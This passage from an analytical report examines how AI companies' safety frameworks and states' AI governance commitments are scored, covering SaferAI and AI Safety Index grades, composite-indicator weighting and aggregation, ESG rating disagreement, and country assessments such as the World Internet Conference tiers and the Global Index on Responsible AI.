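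Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to read G42's scores with some care. It doesn't show favoritism, since a company advised by people who know the criteria would probably meet more of them.

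Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 percent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, almost three times the median of 18 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because their equivalent figure for risk analysis is 28 percent, the same as OpenAI's score, even though Meta and others beat OpenAI on several risk analysis criteria.

The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's four headings and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers do the grading. Five companies therefore have two grades on roughly the same subject:

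| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | AI Safety Index framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The orders nearly match, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, and a difference of one percentage point is too small to support a firm conclusion. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's position to its more explicit commitments on modeling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrasing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all issued new versions of their documents in April 2026, before the panel saw them.

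The levels are much further apart. A B- is close to "robust framework" on the panel's scale, whereas 34 percent is nearer to "partially addressed" than to "moderately addressed" on SaferAI's. Both groups say they use absolute standards, but SaferAI takes its standard from industries with decades of practice. The order of the companies is therefore more reliable than any statement about how good their frameworks are.

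### Thresholds, audits and the authority to stop

Both the panel and SaferAI want numerical thresholds. The panel advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. Some frameworks do contain numbers. One of Anthropic's policies defines large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

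These figures describe how large a disaster would be, but not what probability of disaster the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies set a limit that combined the two. They also found no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, as wanting proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors.

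Graders using Alaga and colleagues' rubric assess whether clear causal pathways connect the thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. The rubric doesn't require numbers. This seems better than a test that does, because a company can state a precise threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own method would miss this flaw, since it checks whether a process exists but not whether it is well designed.

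All three approaches favor outside scrutiny, but a company can earn different marks for promising an independent audit and for having one done. SaferAI gave G42 90 percent for promising yearly external audits and Anthropic 75 percent for promising a review about once a year. Anthropic's review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made anything safer. The index's panel also praised Anthropic's framework for its commitments to third-party audits, but the comments under risk assessment included a complaint that the company had "no independent audit". The two remarks are compatible because the risk assessment domain covers what companies have done, not what they have promised.

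The methods differ most in how they grade the authority to stop a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decisions. SaferAI graded these arrangements under separate criteria, giving OpenAI 90 percent for having the advisory group, 50 percent for the group's ability to challenge management, and 90 percent for board oversight. The index's panel made removing the leadership's power to override the group its top recommendation to OpenAI. In SaferAI's weighted average, that power lowers OpenAI's mark on one criterion out of 65, whereas a reviewer on the panel can mark down the whole framework for it.

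## How weights and averaging rules decide the ranking

The formula that combines marks into a rating determines how much a single weakness, such as the power of OpenAI's leadership to overrule its safety advisers, can lower a company's score. It can also determine which company ranks higher.

The standard guide to this arithmetic is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is about ranking countries, but the formulas work equally well for companies. Anyone who builds a composite index (a single score made from several indicators) has to put the indicators in the same units, decide how much each one counts, and choose a rule for combining them.

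### Putting indicators in the same units

Nobody can sensibly add days of testing to numbers of audits, so the first step, normalization, turns each indicator into a score without units. Suppose three companies test a new model for 10, 12 and 30 days before releasing it. Three common methods give these scores, where $x$ is a company's own figure:

| Method | Formula | 10 days | 12 days | 30 days |
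|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $(x - x_{min})/(x_{max} - x_{min})$ | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| z-score | $(x - \bar{x})/s$ | -0.82 | -0.59 | 1.41 |
| Distance to a target of 40 days | $x/40$ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

In the z-score, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the three figures and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from that average.

Min-max and z-scores depend on which other companies are in the ranking. If a fourth company joins and tests for 110 days, the 30-day company's min-max score falls from 1 to 0.2. Its lead over the 10-day company shrinks to a fifth of what it was, and the 10-day company might overtake it in the total even though neither has changed anything. Min-max can also exaggerate small differences. If the three companies had tested for 10, 11 and 12 days, they would have scored 0, 0.5 and 1, so a two-day gap would have counted as much as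 a twenty-day gap.

Measuring distance to a target avoids both problems, but somebody has to choose the target. The AI Safety Index and Wang and colleagues' yes/no items also avoid these problems, because they measure each company against a fixed description.

### What a weight means

The most common rule for combining scores is the weighted arithmetic mean:

$$S = w_1 I_1 + w_2 I_2 + \dots + w_n I_n$$

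Each $I$ is a normalized indicator and each $w$ its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

The OECD handbook points out that a weight in an average is an exchange rate between criteria. People usually read it as a statement of importance instead. If outside audits have a weight of 0.4 and published reports 0.2, one extra point on audits is worth two on reports, however low the audit score is. Such a rule is called compensatory because a company could score zero on audits and make up for it with published reports.

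The handbook describes many ways to choose weights and calls all of them value judgments. Equal weights are the most common, though they can hide that nobody knows what the weights should be. Experts can instead divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, but this becomes too difficult with more than ten or twelve indicators. The "benefit of the doubt" method uses the data to choose separate weights for each party. In the usual version, these are the weights most favorable to that party, so a company that still ranks behind others has little reason to object to them.

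Some index builders give less weight to indicators with poor data. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford ranking of 36 countries' AI activity, gave "responsible AI" a lower weight because it had few indicators for it, and those relied on data such as conference submissions. That is reasonable for a general ranking of AI activity, but the OECD handbook warns that this approach favors whatever is easy to measure. In AI safety, some of the most important facts, such as how well a company guards its models, are among the hardest to find out.

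Even carefully chosen weights may not have the intended effect. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measured how much of the variation in an index's scores each indicator could account for by itself. They studied six indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that an indicator's influence often differed greatly from its declared weight. This is partly because some indicators vary more than others, and partly because indicators overlap. The overlap often means that no set of weights can give the indicators their declared importance.

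In the AI Safety Index, two domains with the same weight affect the ranking differently because their grades vary by different amounts. Existential safety and governance each count for a sixth of the total, but grades for existential safety run only from F to D+, while those for governance run from F to B. Based on those letter grades, existential safety can separate two companies by at most about 0.2 points overall, compared with 0.5 for governance. Because every company did badly on existential safety, the domain has little effect on their order, even though the index's publisher campaigns on that danger.

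### Replacing the average with the minimum

Two alternatives to the arithmetic mean punish weak spots more. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, and the minimum keeps only the worst one:

$$G = I_1^{w_1} \times I_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times I_n^{w_n} \qquad M = \min(I_1, I_2, \dots, I_n)$$

Take two imaginary companies, scored from 0 to 100 on three equally weighted safeguards:

| | Company A | Company B |
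|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse | 90 | 60 |
| Protection of model weights | 90 | 60 |
| Monitoring of models used inside the company | 20 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 66.7 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 60 |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 |

A leads on the arithmetic mean because its good filters and security make up for its poor monitoring. The minimum counts only the lowest score, so those strengths don't help A, and B leads by 40 points.

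The geometric mean lies between the two. It still lets high scores offset low ones, but the lower a score falls, the more points elsewhere it takes to offset each further point lost. For company A, an extra point on monitoring adds about four and a half times as much as an extra point on filters, whereas under the arithmetic mean both would add the same amount. The OECD handbook therefore predicts that parties with low scores will prefer the arithmetic mean and that the geometric mean will give them more reason to fix their worst problem.

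Both alternatives, the minimum and the geometric mean, penalize failing grades heavily. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index got an F for existential safety. If an F counts as zero, all six score zero under either rule, so Meta and Mistral tie. The minimum also makes the total depend on a single grade, so any error in that grade carries over to the total.

### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

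The grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 allow a test with real companies. These are four of them, with the letters converted to grade points:

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Existential safety | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
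| Governance | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the letters | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Published score | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Meta is well ahead of Z.ai in the published ranking, but Z.ai did better on current harms. Let $w$ be the weight on current harms, and let the other five domains share the rest equally. Meta averages 1.12 on those five and Z.ai averages 0.34, so Z.ai leads when

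$$1.7w + 0.34(1 - w) > 0.7w + 1.12(1 - w)$$

This holds when $w$ is above 43.8 percent. Alibaba passes Meta at a lower weight, 39 percent. In the published index, current harms has a weight of 16.7 percent.

A weight of 44 percent is high but defensible for someone who mainly cares about how AI products affect people now. The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. A parent choosing a chatbot might well care more about children's safety than about Meta's plans for superhuman AI.

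In the table, Alibaba has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in governance, yet its published score is 0.01 lower. Rounding can explain this. The reviewers' average for a domain usually falls between two letters, and the institute seems to print the lower one, since every company's published score is higher than the average of its letters. If Z.ai averaged 0.60 for governance and Alibaba 0.70, Z.ai would get an F and Alibaba a D-. If Z.ai also averaged 1.90 for current harms and Alibaba 1.74, both would get a C-. Z.ai would then be 0.06 points ahead across the two domains, or 0.01 after dividing by six.

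The reviewers' freedom to choose indicator weights can't produce the reversal on its own. It applies only within a domain, so its effects are already in the domain scores, which the institute averages equally. This freedom does help create the fractions that the letter grades don't show.

The 44 percent figure is also approximate, because the published totals are rounded. The true point at which Z.ai passes Meta could be anywhere from about 37 to 49 percent.

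Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains, a relationship called dominance, so no choice of weights can put Meta ahead. Google DeepMind stays ahead whether the grades are combined by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum. The order also doesn't depend on how letters are converted to numbers, as long as a better letter gets a higher number, so the uneven spacing of American grades doesn't affect it.

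Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each score at least as well as the other six companies in every domain, so no choice of weights can put any of the six above them. This settles the order of 18 of the 36 possible pairs, but the order of the other 18 is uncertain. For example, Anthropic appears to be at least as good as OpenAI in every domain because both got a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute writes that OpenAI leads in that domain. Someone who gave risk assessment well over half of the weight could therefore rank OpenAI above Anthropic.

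### Matching the rule to the risk

The choice of rule can rest on more than taste, because harms combine in particular ways and a rule can match those ways well or badly.

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods such as national defense, which protects everyone whether or not they contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases, in which the community gets the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link), or the largest (the best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city's defenses. A wall's strength may depend on the total work its builders put in. If its height varies and the enemy attacks at the lowest point, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, one inside another, the city's protection depends on the highest.

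Harm from AI-related fraud and privacy violations adds up across companies, so an estimate of the total should sum the harm from each. The estimate should also account for how many people use each company's systems, because at the same failure rate, a company with a hundred times as many users does a hundred times as much harm. An index that gives each company one grade leaves out this difference in use.

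Preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful company. If eight companies' models refuse to help with a biological weapon and the ninth's doesn't, a determined user will go to the ninth, and an average over the nine would be misleadingly reassuring. Varian shows that when people's costs differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who makes little effort. Adding people makes a system more reliable when it depends on their combined effort. In Varian's weakest-link model, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member, which suggests that the leading companies' extra precautions against this kind of misuse reduce the risk less than their grades imply.

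Published safety research can be a best-shot good. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and tells everyone how it works, it doesn't matter much that the others found nothing.

Inside a single company, the right rule depends on how the safeguards are arranged. A thief who wants a model's weights needs only one way in, so the minimum fits. But someone who wants help with a weapon may have to get past a filter and then a team that reviews suspicious accounts. If each stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it, 1 percent get through. The same share gets through if the filter stops 99 percent and the team stops none. These arrangements are equally safe, but their arithmetic means are 90 and 49.5, and their minimums are 90 and 0. The correct calculation multiplies the failure rates. It assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic if the trick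 that gets past the filter also gets past the team.

Many cases are mixed. For some of them, Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes a sum that sorts contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones larger weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the imaginary companies above score 48 (A) and 60 (B). A's strengths still raise its score, but not enough to make up for its poor monitoring.

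### Why raters disagree

Experience with another kind of rating suggests that weights and formulas may not be the main source of disagreement, though they are easy to argue about because they are visible.

Investors have long bought ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the ratings are unrelated. They averaged 0.54, while credit ratings correlate at 0.99. For governance alone, the average was 0.30. A company in the top tenth on one provider's ESG rating could be below average on another's.

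To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the providers' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labor practices, and estimated how much weight each provider gave to each category. They could then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One provider judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
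| Scope | One provider counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more weight | 6% |

They also found a halo effect. A company that did well with a provider in one category tended to do well with the same provider in the others. This effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores after they controlled for company and category.

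The 6 percent is consistent with the Meta and Z.ai example. It describes the weights that ESG providers actually used, which evidently didn't differ enough to matter much, while the example concerns what some other set of weights could do to two particular companies. The share also varies by pair of providers. In Berg and colleagues' breakdown, weights account for 22 percent of the disagreement between Sustainalytics and Refinitiv, but only 3 percent between KLD and MSCI, where scope accounts for 81 percent.

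AI ratings, like ESG ratings, differ in scope, measurement and weights. The AI Safety Index differs in scope from SaferAI's ratings because it covers military use and they don't. Measurement would differ if one scorer judged Meta's treatment of whistleblowers by its written policy and another by its conduct, and they would reach opposite results. The ESG findings suggest that rating organizations that want to agree should spend more time on what counts as evidence than on weights. The findings are also a reason to suspect a halo effect in the AI Safety Index, where one reviewer may grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, though that may simply be because it does more.

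The ESG study can't show how large each source of disagreement is for AI. It had six providers and 924 companies, while the AI ratings share only a handful of companies. SaferAI's ratings and the index rank companies similarly, but they share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Agreement among raters wouldn't prove that their ratings were right. Credit raters agree partly because they are all predicting the same well-defined event, a borrower's failure to pay. AI safety has no such event to check most ratings against. Berg and colleagues advise regulators to harmonize what companies disclose and adopt common categories. In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing the ratings themselves, which they say would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could learn to manipulate.

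### Testing a ranking

Fattorini and colleagues cite a review by Greco and colleagues, which found that much of the criticism of composite indices concerns weighting and aggregation, and that researchers had paid less attention to testing the results. The usual test is to change the choices and see how the results change. The OECD handbook suggests leaving out indicators, normalizing differently, and trying other weights and formulas. It distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which shows how much the scores change, from sensitivity analysis, which shows which choice changed them.

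The ranks below come from applying a few of these tests to the letter grades in the AI Safety Index. Tied companies share the higher rank.

| Company | Published | Leaving out any one domain | Giving any one domain half the weight | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | 4 |
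| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 4 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 7 to 8 | 4 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8 to 9 | 9 | 4 |

The top three companies keep their places whichever domain gets extra weight, but fifth, sixth and seventh place are much less stable. If the current harms domain is dropped, xAI moves from seventh to fifth, so a claim that xAI trails its Chinese rivals would depend on that one domain. These ranks are based on rounded letter grades, and the institute could calculate more exact ones from its unrounded scores. It could also draw thousands of random sets of weights and report how often each company finished in each place.

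The non-compensatory method described in the OECD handbook ranks companies without using grade points. It compares them in pairs, and in each domain the company that did better receives that domain's weight as votes. The method then picks the overall order with the most support. Meta beats Z.ai in four domains, loses in one and ties in one. Z.ai would win only if current harms had more than 44.4 percent of the weight, almost the same threshold as under the average, so the result for this pair depends little on the spacing of the grades. A computer can easily check all 362,880 possible orders of nine companies, though the handbook warns that the number grows very quickly as more are added.

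All these tests hold the grades fixed. If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, the larger uncertainty is in the grades, and the most important test would be to recalculate the results leaving out one reviewer at a time. The institute could publish the resulting range for each company without saying which reviewer caused it.

The last remedy is to rely less on the total. A dashboard shows the separate grades side by side, and the AI Safety Index already lists its six domain grades under the overall score. A buyer worried about current harms can read that grade and ignore the rest. Fattorini and colleagues go further and let users of their tool set the weights. A company could also reweight its own ratings and advertise whichever weights put it first, so any reweighted ranking should show its weights alongside the result.

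## Scoring the commitments of states

A company that promises to postpone a training run can do so itself. States instead promise to pass laws, set up institutions, join international networks, and not use AI for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance. Apart from promises about a government's own use of AI, most of these affect frontier models only through companies that the state regulates but does not run. A government can therefore keep all its promises without changing what any developer does.

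In a federation, it is also unclear whose actions count as the country's. Whitford (2026) reported in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that the United States was in the middle of an annual ranking of countries' AI policies on democracy and human rights. She suggested that lawmaking by individual states may explain this, since the White House was prioritizing deregulation. A scorer who counted only federal action might have ranked the country lower.

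### Tiers set by conditions

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes an assessment of how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI outside military settings. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work.

The assessors divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 secondary indicators, which they broke down into 130 yes/no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. This makes 3,120 answers across all countries. The assessors accepted laws, institutions and standards in place on August 31, 2026, and records of action, such as fines and emergency exercises, from January 2024 onward. A general cybersecurity law counts as an AI rule only if it explicitly covers AI, and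 passing a rule doesn't count as carrying it out.

Wang and colleagues added up their yes/no answers about companies. The World Internet Conference team instead wrote conditions for each indicator that place a country in one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The indicator on cross-border enforcement has six conditions:

1. The national accreditation body has signed an international arrangement for recognizing certificates.
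2. The country has signed a regulatory cooperation agreement or joint statement on AI with another country.
3. There is somewhere to take cross-border complaints or disputes about AI.
4. Since 2024, the country has investigated AI cases jointly with others, or exchanged help or information on them.
5. Since 2024, a court or authority has ruled on a foreign AI provider.
6. Rules on compliance or market access cover AI services from abroad.

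| Tier | Conditions a country must meet |
|---|---|
| S | All six |
| A | Both 4 and 5, plus either 3 or 6 |
| B | Either 4 or 5 |
| C | Either 3 or 6 |
| D | None of the combinations above |

"All" works like the minimum rule, since a country loses the tier by failing one condition, while "either" works like a maximum. The result can differ a lot from a count of conditions met. A country that meets every condition except joint investigation has five out of six but gets tier B, while a country with only a complaints office, one joint investigation and one ruling has three but gets tier A. A country that only signs agreements gets a D. The assessors evidently value action over paperwork, which seems right for an indicator about enforcement.

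The report treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The percentages below are the share of tier decisions in each dimension that were S or A. The last column lists the eight indicators on which fewer than 30 percent of countries reached either tier.

| Dimension | S or A | Weakest indicators (countries in S or A, of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Government resources and implementation capacity (7) |
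| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registration, auditing and anomaly detection (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border information sharing and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control of deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5); division of responsibility (about 6); cross-border enforcement (at most 7) |

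Sixteen countries reached the top two tiers for setting standards, and another sixteen for monitoring risks. High-income countries scored higher overall than the rest. Upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group scored about the same, but the poorest group has only three members (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), so that comparison means little.

### Why the assessment has no ranking

The World Internet Conference did not give any country a total score and asked readers not to treat the results as a "judgment or ranking". It chose the 24 countries partly because public information about them was available, and it warns that governments differ in how much they disclose. A "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched.

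Adding up tiers would also treat every B as equal, even though the criteria for a B differ between indicators. For AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a single official document on the subject is enough. A B for the division of responsibility requires the law to spell out duties for at least three kinds of actor, such as developers and regulators.

A total score would also count some facts several times. For example, taking part in an international joint evaluation counts in a country's favor under safety research, benchmarks and international participation. The assessors avoided counting a fact twice within one indicator but allowed it to count under several.

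The assessment covers businesses and research institutions as well as governments, and several conditions depend on what "domestic actors" or "domestic institutions" have published. On safety testing, a country reaches tier A if its institutions have published red-team results for particular models and evaluations of whole systems or agents. Companies' own safety reports are among the accepted sources. A country could therefore reach "relatively stable arrangements" because it happens to host a conscientious developer, even if its government had never asked for a test. This is a sensible way to describe a country's capacity, but as a score for the state's commitments, it gives the government credit for promises made by others.

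### Commitments and implementation in the Global Index on Responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) does rank countries, and it covers 135. A local researcher in each country collected evidence for the period from November 2023 through September 2025. The researchers found 376 laws, policies and similar documents ("frameworks") and 828 government initiatives. Unlike the World Internet Conference team, they counted only what national or federal governments had done, except where international law such as the EU's AI Act binds a country directly.

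Their subject is also broader. The index is about human rights, so it covers gender equality, labor protection and the government's own use of AI as well as safety. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, explain how they combined all this. There are five equally weighted dimensions, and each has three parts:

| Part | Weight | Indicators across all dimensions |
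|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 60% | 17, on frameworks and government initiatives |
| Civil society engagement | 10% | 5, on outside groups' work and their access to policymaking |
| Enabling conditions | 30% | 15, from existing data on matters such as the rule of law |

Oddly, these weights count a country's policy on AI safety and security as much as the share of its electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. Each carries 3 percent of the total before penalties. Safety and security policy is one of four policy indicators in its dimension ($\frac{1}{5} \times 0.6 \times \frac{1}{4}$), and low-carbon electricity is one of two enabling conditions in another ($\frac{1}{5} \times 0.3 \times \frac{1}{2}$). When the team left out one indicator at a time, leaving out low-carbon electricity changed countries' ranks the most.

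The index scores commitment and implementation separately within each policy indicator. A country can earn up to 22 points, 16 for its frameworks and 6 for initiatives that implement them or that stand alone where no framework exists. Up to 12 of the 16 framework points are for a document's type and legal force. The rest depend on factors such as whether the government consulted anyone and how much of the topic the document covers.

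A law with full marks and no sign of implementation scores 16 out of 22, or 73 percent. Three initiatives with no law behind them score 27 percent. That gives a lot of credit for promises in an index that aims to distinguish them from protection. A binding document can also earn only one point more than a non-binding one of the same type, which seems a small reward for being enforceable.

For implementation, a state earns two points per initiative, up to a maximum of six, regardless of what the initiatives are. Three training programs would earn six points, while a single independent oversight body would earn two. This matters because governments mostly provide training. Adams and colleagues found courses and workshops in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in only 28 and systems for monitoring and evaluation in 22.

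They avoid much of this trouble in their written findings by reporting counts instead of scores. Where a country had a framework on a topic, they found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases overall and 45 percent in developing countries. They found frameworks on transparency most often, but in 60 percent of those cases they found no evidence that the government had acted on them.

The last indicator is meant to measure restraint. The researchers looked for credible evidence that governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or mass biometric surveillance, and found it in 35 countries. One documented case takes 4 percent off a country's score, and four or more take off 10 percent, so a score of 60 would fall to 54 at worst. Adams and colleagues concede that a government engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. The evidence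 also depends on journalists and campaigners being free to look for it, so an open country may lose points for conduct that would go unreported in a secretive one.

According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, Norway came first with 74.66 out of 100. The United States scored 53.34 and China 43.58, against a global average of about 35. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking with different weights and normalization methods. They then published a range of places for each country, leaving out its best and worst results. Norway was first throughout. The United States ranked 27th, with a range from 21st to 33rd. China ranked 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, so its place depends more on the method than that of the United States does.

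### Scoring legal strength

Both assessments distinguish binding rules from non-binding ones, but "binding" is only one part of what makes a commitment legally strong. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Robert Keohane and their colleagues proposed three parts for agreements between states:

- *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties.
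- *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines what they must do.
- *Delegation* is how much authority they give third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can each be high or low regardless of the others. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but delegation was low because the two governments largely interpreted the treaties themselves. Abbott and colleagues ranked the possible combinations on a rough ordinal scale from hard law to soft, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least.

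Their scheme can be stretched to cover domestic law and company pledges. The grades below are a rough application to three commitments from different settings:

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | High: a legal duty, with fines | Medium: names the tasks, but asks for "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it | High: the European Commission enforces it, and EU judges can review its fines |
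| US companies' joint commitment | Low: "morally binding" | Medium: clear about a board committee, vague about "robust" controls | Low: auditors check controls, but nobody can rule on a breach |
| Statements after the Trump-Xi talks | Unclear, probably low | Low: no published terms | None announced |

Article 55 scores higher than the companies' accord on obligation and delegation, and about the same on precision. It therefore ranks first unless nearly all the weight goes to the accord's clause on board committees, which is more precise than Article 55's duty to keep a model adequately secure. A treaty limit on training compute could be more precise than either.

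President Trump signed the accord along with the companies, but its four layers are all tasks for the companies, and it is hard to find anything the government itself promised to do. It would be a mistake to score the accord as a strong commitment by the American state just because the president signed it.

### Commitments with no published text

The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 are harder to score. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*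 (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

These three descriptions may or may not refer to the same commitment. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and keeping AI under human control is a much wider aim than keeping people involved in military decisions. Even Bessent's version leaves open whether a person who approves a hundred targets at once counts as involved.

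A state can bind itself without signing anything. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements had bound it to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A court or scorer could check that commitment because France specified what it would stop doing, but neither could check a promise of unspecified guardrails.

A scorer would do better to mark the talks "not scorable", print the competing accounts next to that entry, and add no points to any total. A zero, the score Wang and colleagues gave when a company published no evidence, would be wrong if the two governments reached a real understanding in private, because it would treat them as if they had never discussed the matter. Giving credit for Bessent's version would be worse, because any government could then raise its score by describing a meeting favorably. If the governments later release a text,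 the scorer can grade that.

### Effects on frontier developers

Adeleke and colleagues say they don't measure whether governance works, and the index doesn't assess AI companies. All six companies behind the White House accord are American, yet the United States ranks 27th and Norway ranks first. That order may be reasonable as a guide to where rights have the most support in policy, but it is very little help in judging which governments can make a frontier developer change its plans.

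The AI Act shows the problem. Between the index's two editions, Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases in which a country gained an enforceable rule on some topic. The AI Act, with some help from other EU law, accounts for 51 of them because it applies in the 21 EU countries they assessed and covers up to ten topics in each. Residents of each country gain real, separate protections, but OpenAI and Google largely face a single law, which the index counts many times. The index also leaves out the Commission's enforcement of the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, because the researchers looked for implementation only at the national level.

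Under the World Internet Conference's criteria, a country could reach the top tier on each of the three most widespread indicators without any developer doing anything differently.

| Indicator | Countries in S or A | What the top tier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | 16 | National standards, a seat on an international committee, a certification or testing scheme, a work plan and recent updates |
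| Monitoring risks | 16 | A responsible body, regular risk reports, warnings and updates |
| International participation | 14 | Memberships, signatures, joint evaluations and hosting a conference |

All of these may be useful, and some probably influence companies indirectly. But a standard can be voluntary, and a country gets credit for copying an international standard word for word.

The indicator on control of deployment comes much closer to measuring an effect. Only five countries reached tier S or A, which both require that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. But a country whose rules worked so well that regulators never needed to step in could not rise above tier B. The system also doesn't have to be a frontier model, so action against a minor app might be enough.

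More than half of the countries reached the top two tiers for laws and policies, which require at least an investigation, a penalty or a regulatory meeting about a specific AI product. Countries therefore do well on some measures that can burden developers, although a meeting counts even if it doesn't change any decision.

A scorer can't assume that developers are becoming more open just because governments are becoming better organized. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that government-backed AI safety and security institutes have spread to more countries. It also reports that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This drop doesn't show that the institutes failed, since most can't compel disclosure, an average can fall when the mix of companies changes, and transparency might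 have dropped further without the institutes.

To measure the effect directly, a scorer would have to look at developers' decisions, such as postponing a release or adding a test, and find out which ones a law or regulator caused. The usual method would compare companies under a law with similar companies outside it. Article 55 leaves few companies for such a comparison, because nearly all the leading American developers sell in Europe. Developers' internal records would be better evidence. A regulator could ask each developer to list the safeguards it added to meet a legal duty, and have an outside evaluator check the dates against the company's earlier plans.

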